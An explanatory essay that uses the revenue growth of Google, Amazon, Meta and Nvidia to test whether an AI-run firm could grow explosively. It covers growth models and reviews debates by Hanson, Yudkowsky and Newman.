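# Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia as precedents for explosive growth in AI-run firms

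## What an organizational explosion would be

An organizational explosion is growth in which an organization's gains speed up its further gains so much that it outgrows the economy around it. The term adapts the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a cleverer successor. Companies also work on themselves when they retrain staff, reorganize departments and write software for their own use, which raises the question of whether a company might go through something similar. That question has become more pressing with the prospect of AI-run firms, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

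The usual test cases are Google, Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Nvidia, which designs the chips that run much of today's AI. The first three are platforms, companies whose products connect users, sellers or developers and gain value as more of them join. Nvidia can be grouped with them because the software that programmers write for its chips makes the chips more useful to other programmers. None of the four outgrew the world economy, and some people take this as evidence that no firm will.

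An organizational explosion concerns how large one organization becomes relative to everything else, unlike Good's explosion, which is about a machine's capability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as gross world product rising by more than 30 percent a year. World output could grow that fast without an organizational explosion if thousands of firms kept their existing shares of it.

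Fast growth alone does not qualify either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists some of the fastest-growing American companies of recent years, and several of them did not grow through self-improvement. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion of revenue in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C drug. Cheniere Energy doubled its revenue between 2021 and 2022 when the price of natural gas jumped. Both companies' revenues then leveled off and fell within two years. Outside demand had set the pace, and the higher sales did not speed up further growth.

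### Three growth laws

Let x be the size of a firm, say its yearly revenue in billions of dollars, and t the time in years. Then dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and dividing it by x gives the growth rate.

Under exponential growth the rate is a constant g:

dx/dt = gx, which gives x(t) = x₀ exp(gt), where x₀ is the starting size.

The doubling time is 0.693/g, whatever the firm's size. With g = 0.5 per year, a firm takes 1.39 years to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $100 billion to $200 billion.

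Logistic growth begins in the same way and then meets a ceiling K:

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K).

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. With g = 0.5 again and a ceiling of $10 billion, the firm takes 1.6 years to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion, another 2.0 years to reach $4 billion and another 3.6 years to reach $8 billion. It can't double again because $16 billion is above the ceiling.

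Hyperbolic growth needs only a small change to the exponential law, an exponent slightly above 1:

dx/dt = gx^(1+e), with e greater than zero.

The growth rate is now gx^e, so it rises with size. If x = 1 at the start, g = 0.5 and e = 0.5, integrating gives 2 − 2/√x = t/2, and therefore x(t) = 1/(1 − t/4)². The denominator reaches zero at t = 4, so x grows without limit as t approaches 4. The firm quadruples in the first two years, again in the next year, and again in the following half year.

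| Year | Exponential | Logistic (K = 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 4.5 | infinite |
| 8 | 54.6 | 8.6 | none |

After one year the three firms are hard to tell apart, which is a good part of the difficulty in this subject.

No firm's revenue will become infinite, so the hyperbolic law stops describing anything real where the curve turns vertical. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and jokingly projected that it would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. He reads such infinities as a sign that the model neglects some factor that becomes important outside the range in which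 it works. One candidate is the time people need to adopt an innovation, which the equations assume to be zero.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that help build their successors, analyzes how delay affects growth. It calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero, growth can accelerate enormously but cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit into the interval. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shorten toward zero quickly enough. In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for example, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so the whole infinite series ends after four years.

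A nuclear reactor shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time each loop takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released with a delay. According to Yudkowsky, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor if all the neutrons had been released immediately.

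For a company, a round might be a product release or the construction of a data center, and neither can be made instantaneous. In a realistic explosion, the company would therefore grow steadily, then at an accelerating rate, then at a faster but again steady rate, and finally plateau. Here, an organization has exploded if the accelerating stretch lasts long enough for it to outgrow the economy around it.

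### Why the platforms had the best chance so far

Most businesses are unlikely to grow faster as they get larger. A restaurant chain that doubles its branches needs twice as many cooks and kitchens, and opening its thousandth branch does not make the food in the first one taste better. Platforms could double their users without doubling their staff and facilities, and new users made the service better for existing ones.

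Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user or making one more unit. For software it is close to zero. Kades (2019), in *A Consistent if not Unified Vision*, gives the example of Google's online calendar, which costs Google little more to update for 100 million users than for a fraction of that number.

A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as others join. A messaging app with one user is worthless. With ten users it offers 45 possible conversations and with twenty it offers 190, so a newcomer has more reason to join the larger app even if the two are otherwise identical. (People do not want to talk to everyone, so value grows more slowly than the count of pairs.)

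Software leverage is the ability of a few engineers to serve any number of users, because they write code once and copy it. An engineer who fixes a fault in a phone's alarm clock fixes it for every owner who installs the update, while a watchmaker repairs one watch at a time. Software leverage differs from marginal cost, which is about money, because it is about how many people a company needs. A company could make copies cheaply and still need a large staff to answer its customers.

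Together, these properties removed the usual reasons for growth to slow. Each additional user cost almost nothing to serve, made the product more attractive to the next, and required almost no new staff. Each gain in size gave a firm more money and more ability to attract users for the next gain, which is the feedback that an e above zero represents in the hyperbolic law. No earlier kind of firm had such good conditions for turning its gains into further growth. This description fits Amazon and Nvidia less well, because Amazon also has to deliver parcels and each Nvidia chip costs a substantial amount to make.

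### Profit, data and better tools

What a firm feeds back matters as much as how cheaply it can grow. A firm that reinvests a constant share of its profit in more of the same, at a constant return, grows exponentially and no faster. Roodman illustrates this with a whole economy. It starts with one unit each of labor, physical capital, skills and technology, which together yield one unit of output, and each round it can add to each stock as many units as it produced. If technology stays fixed while the other three stocks grow, output runs 1, 2, 4, 8. If technology grows too, it makes the other inputs more productive as they become more plentiful, and output runs 1, 4, 36 and then 1,764.

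Data creates another kind of feedback loop. Clicks on a search engine's results show which ones were helpful, so the results get better and more people use it. This can raise a firm's growth rate for some time. But the thousandth click on the same result adds less information than the tenth, and the loop improves the product without making the firm's engineers any faster at inventing the next improvement.

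Better tools do make them quicker. The economist Robin Hanson described the pattern in a 2008 essay, "Fund UberTool?", which opens a published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Sometimes the chain closes into a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid strong, a whole set of tools may improve together very fast. Hanson added that such bursts usually run out quickly. Only this loop is self-improvement in the sense that the argument about explosions needs, because only here does a gain raise the firm's ability to make gains. (Data can enter it too, when a company uses the data to train AI systems that then do its research.)

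Economists' standard model of research can show whether the tool loop accelerates. In this model, progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where A is the quality of the tools and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers often duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero because the easy ideas are found first. With a fixed human staff, progress is proportional to A^(1−β), so growth is slower than exponential however good the tools become. If the researchers are AI programs running on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the programs' efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and progress becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the hyperbolic law with e = λ − β, and it holds if λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.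 The 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews the measurements for software research and finds that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

### How an explosion would look in the accounts

An explosion would show up in the data as a growth rate that rises with the firm's size and a growing share of world output. Either sign can be misleading on its own.

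Any company that grows faster than the world economy gains share for a while. Epoch AI puts global output at roughly $110 trillion a year. If a firm with $100 billion of revenue grew by 50 percent a year while the world economy grew by 3 percent, its revenue would match world output in about nineteen years. This is unlikely because growth rates that high fall as firms get larger. A firm whose growth rate did not fall as it got larger would be evidence of an organizational explosion.

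Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains, for countries, why the two signs belong together. Shares stay constant if everyone grows exponentially at the same rate, but if everyone follows the same hyperbolic law, the larger party grows faster and its share rises. Under the law worked out above, firms of size 4 and size 1 would reach 16 and 1.8 after a year, so the larger firm's lead would grow from 4:1 to 9:1 with no difference in skill or luck. Forethought considers it less likely that a company could outgrow the rest of the world than that a country could, but still "strikingly plausible", and describes the piece as speculative.

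Dividing a company's revenue by world output overstates its share, because world output counts only the value each firm adds, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. A shop that buys a coat for $90 and sells it for $100 has $100 in revenue but adds only $10 to world output.

Run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year and which fast-growing companies often publish, needs similar care. Suppose a firm earned $1 billion in every month of last year, and its monthly revenue climbs evenly this year from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December. It books $18 billion this year against $12 billion last year, a gain of 50 percent. But its December run rate is $24 billion, so comparing that with last year's booked revenue makes it look as if revenue has doubled. Multiplying one exceptional month by twelve can distort the comparison even more. Comparisons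 over time should use the same measure throughout.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even accurate measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the form of the growth law is already known. For example, growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third could be the start of a hyperbola, but a curve with that pattern can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite in finite time. A few years of spectacular growth at one company are therefore weak evidence for an explosion, and a slowdown is weak evidence against one unless its cause is known.

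### Four kinds of limit

The causes fall into four groups, each acting on a different part of the growth laws. Market size and demand set the ceiling K, because a firm cannot sell more than its customers want and can pay for. Internal limits act on e and can push it to zero or below. They include the difficulty of coordinating a larger organization, duplication (λ) and the scarcity of ideas (β).

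Physical capital, meaning chips, buildings and power supply, limits how short the generation time can be. Feedback loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for a program that rewrites the instructions around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. A firm can finish the short loops quickly and still have to wait for the long ones. Physical capital is therefore a bottleneck, an input that sets the pace of the whole process because more of the other inputs cannot replace it.

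Outside checks come from rivals who copy or undercut the firm, governments that regulate it or break it up, and a public that turns hostile. Copying matters for the hyperbolic law because a follower that takes over the leader's discoveries without paying to make them can keep pace from a smaller base. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to its own argument about countries.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the economy-wide question, ends with a similar list of open points: the intensity of regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, the economic value of superhuman abilities and the possible speed of automation. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

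## How fast Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia grew

Google, Amazon and Meta grew fastest while they were small, and their growth rates fell as they got larger. By contrast, Nvidia's three fastest years since first reaching $1 billion in yearly revenue all came when it was already taking in more than $25 billion a year.

The table gives each company's reported revenue in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Google" means its parent company, Alphabet, from 2015 on. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 is listed under 2025. Peak growth excludes years that started from less than $1 billion in revenue, because growth from a tiny base means little. Google's revenue in 1999, for instance, was only $220,000, according to socalTECH (2004). A growth rate has fallen "for good" if it has not recovered in any later full year. The shares of world output use Epoch AI's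 figure of $110 trillion and overstate each firm's weight, because revenue is larger than value added.

| | Google | Amazon | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2005 | 6.1 | 8.5 | under 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Revenue, 2010 | 29.3 | 34.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Revenue, 2015 | 75.0 | 107.0 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| Revenue, 2020 | 182.5 | 386.1 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| Revenue, 2025 | 402.8 | 716.9 | 201.0 | 215.9 |
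| 2025 revenue as a share of world output | 0.37% | 0.65% | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| Peak yearly growth | 118% (2004) | 68% (2000) | 88% (2011) | 126% (fiscal 2024) |
| Growth in the third quarter of 2026 | 25% | 12% | 26% | 103% |
| Below 50% for good since | 2008 | 2001 | 2017 | not yet |
| Below 25% for good since | 2022 | 2021 | unsettled | not yet |
| Years from $1bn to $10bn | 3 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Years from $10bn to $100bn | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

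The last two rows are a rough test of the growth laws. A firm growing exponentially takes the same time for every tenfold increase, one nearing a ceiling takes longer each time, and one growing hyperbolically takes less each time. Google, Amazon and Meta took longer for the second tenfold increase than for the first, while Nvidia took less time.

A fall below 25 percent growth is less reliably permanent than a fall below 50 percent. Meta grew by less than 25 percent in each year from 2022 to 2025, then by 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet came close to returning to 25 percent in the same quarter. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) gives revenue of $127.58 billion, up from $102.35 billion a year earlier, an increase of 24.7 percent that is rounded to 25 in the title.

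### Google

Google's growth began with the data loop in search, where users' clicks help improve the results. Google earns money by auctioning ad space on the results page. Advertisers bid on a search term and pay only when somebody clicks their ad. Since 2002, Google has ranked the bids by the price offered multiplied by the chance of a click.

Suppose a hotel offers $2 a click and one searcher in a hundred clicks on its ad, while a travel agent offers $1 and three in a hundred click. The hotel's bid is worth 2 cents each time its ad appears and the agent's is worth 3 cents, so Google gives the agent the top spot. The agent pays just enough to stay ahead, about 67 cents a click, and Google earns 2 cents per appearance. If Google had ranked by price alone, the hotel would have won at about $1 a click and Google would have earned 1 cent. Better predictions of who will click therefore raise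 revenue even if the number of users and advertisers stays the same. More searches also provide data that improves those predictions.

Google also paid for growth by placing ads on other companies' sites and sharing the proceeds. Computerworld New Zealand reported that in the last quarter of 2004 these partners brought in $490 million, 48 percent of Google's revenue, and kept $378 million of that $490 million. Foreign markets also added to growth, rising from 43 percent of revenue in 2006 to 48 percent in 2007.

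Ranking and click prediction improved Google's product, but self-improvement in the stricter sense came from tools that its engineers wrote for each other. One was MapReduce, a program from 2003 that let an engineer spread a calculation over thousands of machines without managing them. Such tools probably helped Google improve search and ads faster than its rivals could, but its revenue growth still slowed.

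Google's early growth rate depends on how its revenue is counted. CNN/Money (2004), citing Google's stock market filing, reported that revenue rose 177 percent in 2003, to $961.9 million. Tech Monitor (2004) noted that Google took in more in the first quarter of 2004 than in all of 2002. Computerworld New Zealand reported that revenue grew 118 percent in 2004, to $3.2 billion, which implies almost $1.5 billion for 2003. The two figures for 2003 most likely differ because Google had begun to count the full price of ads on partner sites as revenue and the partners' share as a cost.

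Google's revenue growth slowed steadily after 2004. Google (2008) reported growth of 51 percent for the last quarter of 2007. For the next quarter it reported revenue of $5.19 billion, up 42 percent from $3.66 billion a year earlier. Advertising supplied 99 percent of revenue in 2005, 2006 and 2007, according to Search Engine Land's *Google 10K*, so almost every improvement had to raise revenue through advertisers. Google's staff grew by 57 percent in 2007, about as fast as its revenue.

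Alphabet's revenue grew by 15 percent in 2025, to $402.8 billion, according to Verdict. Yearly growth rose to 25 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of Google Cloud, which rents out computers and AI models. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103 percent, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion, and this increase made up about three fifths of Alphabet's total increase. Search revenue rose by 12 percent. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If Pichai is right, the old search loop has sped up, but with a modest effect on sales so far.

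### Amazon

Low prices brought shoppers to Amazon, and the shoppers attracted outside sellers, who pay Amazon a fee to list their goods on its site. The wider choice brought more shoppers. Amazon could then spread the cost of its website and warehouses over more orders and cut prices again.

In this loop, people or machines have to pick, pack and deliver each extra order. Amazon's growth was slower than Google's but lasted longer. After the internet bubble burst, its revenue growth fell from 68 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2001, then stayed between about 20 and 41 percent every year from 2002 to 2020. Over those nineteen years revenue rose more than a hundredfold, an average of 29 percent a year. Of the four companies, Amazon came closest to plain exponential growth.

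Amazon has improved its own operations with warehouse software, robots and computing services built for its programmers. In 2006 it began renting such computing services to other companies as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the growth these services have brought Amazon since then has come from selling them rather than from improving its own operations.

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales grew by 39 percent to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS brought in 23 percent of Amazon's sales and 63 percent of its operating income. Outside AWS, sales rose by 6 percent in North America and 5 percent in other countries. Those two figures understate retail growth, because Amazon's yearly Prime Day sale fell mostly in the second quarter of 2026 but entirely in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon says total growth would have been about 16 percent instead of 12 without the shift. Over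 the first nine months of the year, which include the sale in both years, total sales also grew by 16 percent, to $584.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Amazon gana 113.587 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, attributes gains in retail market share to wider selection and faster delivery, two of the original steps in the loop. He also said that no business has yet had a trillion dollars of revenue and that "we may have two of them in the next 5-10 years". If its revenue grew by a steady 12 to 16 percent a year, Amazon would pass $1 trillion in 2028, thirteen years after it passed $100 billion. Its successive tenfold increases in revenue would then have taken seven, nine and thirteen years.

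### Meta

Facebook started with a pure network effect, since people joined because their friends were there. It used its record of who knows whom, called the social graph, to decide whose posts to show each user. From 2006 it gathered these posts into a feed, and it learned from each user's reactions which posts would hold their attention. Longer visits let Facebook show more ads. The same data helped advertisers reach likely buyers, which made each ad worth more.

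Facebook's revenue growth fell to 37 percent in 2012, then rose to 55 percent in 2013 and 58 percent in 2014, though the company was much larger by then. Growth rose because people had moved from computers to phones and Facebook had begun to put ads in the feed on phones. This gave it a new place to sell ads but did not start an explosion, and growth slowed again once most of that space was full, to 27 percent by 2019. In 2022 revenue fell by 1 percent.

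Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26 percent higher than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Daily users of its apps rose 3 percent to 3.64 billion. The company showed 10 percent more ads, or about 7 percent more per user, and the average price of an ad rose 14 percent. The increases in users, ads per user and price multiply to the 26 percent rise in revenue. More than half of the growth came from higher ad prices, and the smallest part came from new users, which is the part a network effect would supply.

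Higher prices may mean that Meta's systems have become better at finding buyers, or that advertisers have more to spend. Meta's finance chief takes the first view. The company says its AI investments already bring in substantial extra ad revenue through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Q3 revenue soars 26% to $64.6B, net income surges 264%* (2026). Meta gave no figure, and it has an interest in making this claim while it spends heavily on AI. Even if the claim is correct, the extra revenue comes mostly from the data loop, not from self-improvement in the strict sense.

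### How rare such growth is

In October 2025 Epoch AI found seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue in less than ten years, though the count includes Google, which took ten. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, and Walmart nine. The median growth rate was 1.3x a year. Epoch AI made the count to judge OpenAI's projection that its own revenue would grow by the same amount in about three years.

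Growing tenfold at 1.3x a year takes about nine years (ln 10 / ln 1.3 = 8.8). The median of the seven durations is eight years, which corresponds to 1.33x a year, or 1.3x when rounded.

Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues, so it asked three AI models and checked some of their answers by hand. It may therefore have missed cases. It left out companies that grew mainly by buying others. It counts from the first year with revenue above $10 billion, or from the year before if revenue then was closer to $10 billion, so starting revenues range from $9 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI adjusts some of its other comparisons to 2024 dollars but does not say whether it did so here. Tesla's inclusion suggests that it did, because Tesla's highest reported revenue by then was $97.7 billion, in 2024. An inflation adjustment would also explain why some of the durations differ from those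 in the table above.

Several hundred American companies now have revenue above $10 billion, so seven successes in fifty years is a rate of roughly one in fifty at best. Doubling revenue in a single year from above $10 billion is rarer still. Epoch AI found four cases (Gilead, Cheniere and Nvidia twice) among what must be thousands of company-years. It counted only American firms, so it left out ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which went from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years.

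*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), by the economists Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok, similarly found that few ordinary listed companies had grown at high rates for long. Long-run growth in profits persisted no more than chance would predict, so a firm's fast growth in one period is a poor guide to its growth in the next.

Successful firms have been growing faster over time, however. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) finds that going from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and Facebook 11, and estimates that this time has been shrinking by about 40 percent a decade. Its dates are imprecise. Amazon passed $1 billion in 1999, not 1997, so it took 16 years. The trend holds after this correction, but it rests on a handful of firms that analysts picked because they had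 succeeded. As Epoch AI mentions, part of the trend also arises because $100 billion is a smaller share of the economy than it used to be.

### Nvidia's growth and its customers' spending

Nvidia designs chips that do many simple calculations at once, which it first sold for video game graphics. Other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips, so Nvidia can multiply its output without building factories as long as its suppliers keep up. By October 2026, its commitments to buy from them had reached $390 billion. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for other work, from weather models to AI. Programs written in CUDA usually have to be rewritten to run on other companies' chips. Each new program makes Nvidia's chips more useful, higher sales pay for the next design, and better chips attract more programmers. Nvidia also uses its chips to help design their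 successors, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, but it is hard to say how much time this saves.

For the quarter ended October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier and 20 percent from the previous quarter. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of that revenue. The quarter's total is equivalent to $463 billion a year, or 0.42 percent of world output. No company in Epoch AI's comparison grew as fast from as large a base.

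The timing suggests that customers' spending, more than Nvidia's loop, set the pace of growth. In the eight years after CUDA's release, revenue rose only from $4.1 billion to $5.0 billion, about 2.5 percent a year, although the software was attracting programmers throughout. Revenue was flat in fiscal 2023, at $27 billion. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, customers rushed to buy chips for AI, and Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in each of the next two fiscal years. But Nvidia had started to ship a much better chip, the H100, only weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of the new chip from the effect of the new demand.

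In the latest quarter Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include all its research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. This also suggests that more money would not have sped up its growth much, since otherwise Nvidia would have had good reason to spend more on research. Its growth rate has not risen steadily with its size. It was 126 percent in fiscal 2024, 114 percent in 2025, 65 percent in 2026 and 103 percent in the latest quarter.

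Nvidia sells to a fairly small group of buyers. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of data center products in the quarter, 71 percent more than a year before (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, up 195 percent, and accounted for more than half of the added revenue. Blackwood (2026) concludes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia's results now depend mainly on demand for AI infrastructure.

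Some of this demand comes from the other three firms. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) for 2026. Alphabet plans $195 billion to $205 billion, as TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports, and Meta plans $135 billion to $145 billion. Amazon's free cash flow, its cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was negative $42.4 billion over the past twelve months, and Meta's was negative $2.1 billion in the quarter. Nvidia could keep doubling for a while if these companies borrowed more or if other buyers replaced their spending, but it cannot grow faster than its customers' budgets for long.

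The loop still affects who receives the money. Nvidia kept a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of about 75 percent while its sales doubled. Buyers with an equally good alternative would probably have forced the price down. One round of the loop may also have become shorter. Nvidia says large customers put its newest system, Vera Rubin, into operation in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

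Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, after adjusting for the timing of Prime Day, and cloud led the growth at Alphabet and Amazon. When Google buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, the same wave of AI spending appears first in Nvidia's revenue and then in Google's, so the four firms' growth rates in 2026 are not independent evidence.

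## The view that the platforms are evidence against an explosion

None of the four companies has reached 1 percent of world output, even when revenue is used in place of value added. Some people who doubt that any firm could grow explosively see this as the result of a long experiment. They argue that thousands of companies have spent decades and large sums trying to improve how they work, that the platforms did so under the best conditions anyone had seen, and that all of them stayed small relative to the economy. Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument about a hypothetical company in 2008, before most of that record existed.

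### UberTool and Engelbart's lab

In the exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists with a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that people can use to improve the other tools in the set, and it wants millions of dollars to fund repeated rounds of improvement. It might sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that large. He counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history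 that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building a set of computer tools that would quickly improve each other, and he then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text on which the web runs. Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, but he had understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build computer tools. Hanson thought the conditions for a takeoff could hardly have been better.

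Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, concluded that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled through time to see a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If Hanson is right, UberTool's secrecy would cut it off from the main source of its own improvement.

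One lab is a small sample, and this one ran out of money. A team that had kept its funding for thirty years and still stalled would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky instead argued that the lab failed because its output improved its own abilities too slowly and too weakly. Better software made ideas easier to type up but did little to help people come up with them. The lab also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a team makes 1 percent of the technology it uses, a 50 percent gain in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

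A reader of the debate objected that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. Engineers now design each generation of processors on computers that contain the previous one, and they share their work using networks and tools like those he had imagined. On this view the loop continued across the whole economy, and Engelbart's team received almost none of the gain.

Hanson's account of competition allows for strong feedback in an economy without any one firm pulling far ahead of the others. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks of information, shared standards and firms' reliance on each other for supplies. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced much less unequal results than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others. This weakens the claim that feedback always fades, but it supports the narrower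 claim that one organization rarely keeps the benefits.

### Organizations as superhuman intelligences

A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, extended the comparison from labs that build tools to organizations in general. The post, by a user called sbenthall, begins with the familiar worry that a sufficiently intelligent machine would improve its own mind and become a superintelligence. It defines an organization as a group of people who coordinate, together with their computers. Such a group often pursues its goals far better than one person could. It can also raise money, buy computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research, all of which improve its own thinking. By this standard, superhuman intelligences that work on themselves already exist.

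Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had told sbenthall that organizations did not qualify because they are not better than people at everything people do, and because the brains inside them have to fit in a skull. Sbenthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, and that organizations already do part of their thinking in data centers.

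Despite the title's suggestion that an explosion is not a worry, sbenthall concluded that people should worry about organizations whose motives are very unlike human ones. Another participant in the discussion completed the argument against an explosion by reasoning that an organization that wanted to become far more powerful, and easily could, would have done so already, so nobody should expect a sudden jump without a specific reason. The same person thought that being completely digital could be such a reason, and critics of the precedent begin with that possibility.

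Other commenters suggested why organizations stay bounded, citing the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that companies gain less from each addition as they grow, while cities gain more. One commenter warned that diminishing returns prove less than people assume, because they mean only that each unit of input adds less output than the one before. Historians find diminishing returns to research in the same centuries in which humanity made its greatest advances.

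A small calculation supports the warning. Suppose a firm's output rises with the 0.9th power of its staff. If the staff doubles every year, output still grows by 87 percent a year. If the firm must pay for new staff from its own output, its growth rate falls slowly as it gets larger. A firm growing at 50 percent a year with $1 billion of output would be growing at about 30 percent with $100 billion. Returns that diminish this mildly rule out hyperbolic growth, but they would not have stopped a platform's growth early.

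### Newman's manufacturing company

Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for the program that became Google Docs, makes this case with a parable in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). The owner of a small factory hires engineers to find better production methods. Costs fall, profits rise, and the owner spends the profits on more research. Soon the company hires the best graduates every year, then it makes everything on Earth, and within half a century it has colonies on other planets. The story is deliberately silly. Real companies do hire engineers, cut costs and reinvest profits in research, but none has taken over the world this way.

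He explains this with the return on research. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 percent more efficient. The firm saves $300,000 a year and needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost, ignoring interest.

This result depends heavily on the size of the firm. If a firm that spent $1 billion a year on production bought the same improvement for the same $5 million, it would save $30 million a year and recover the cost in two months. A discovery costs the same however many units it improves, so research pays better as a firm grows, and it should have paid best at companies with billions of users. Newman's calculation explains well why small manufacturers do not grow explosively. To explain why Google did not, he also has to show that improvements become harder to find or that the market fills up.

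Newman argues that growth slows both because markets saturate and because research brings diminishing returns. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until the market became saturated around 2015. Facebook's early research into core features brought enormous returns, while the tens of billions of dollars it later spent on the "metaverse", a virtual world, had brought little return by 2023. He also cites a rule from aircraft production, in which the labor per plane fell by 20 percent with each doubling of the total number built. Each further 20 percent reduction therefore required building as many planes as had been built before.

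In the comments, where he writes as snewman, Newman gave an example of feedback that fades. Ten million copies of an AI with an IQ of 180 design a successor with an IQ of 190, and copies of the successor design one with 195. Each gain is half the previous one, so the series approaches 200 without passing it. If each gain were larger than the one before, the series would have no ceiling. Newman says that only evidence can settle which kind of series AI research will follow, and he stresses the "might" in his title. A commenter pointed him to a model of AI research by Davidson, who put the chance of an accelerating phase driven by software alone at about 65 percent. Newman called himself somewhat more conservative but gave no figure. His description of AI as a tool for routine coding is out of date, but the argument from companies does not depend on it.

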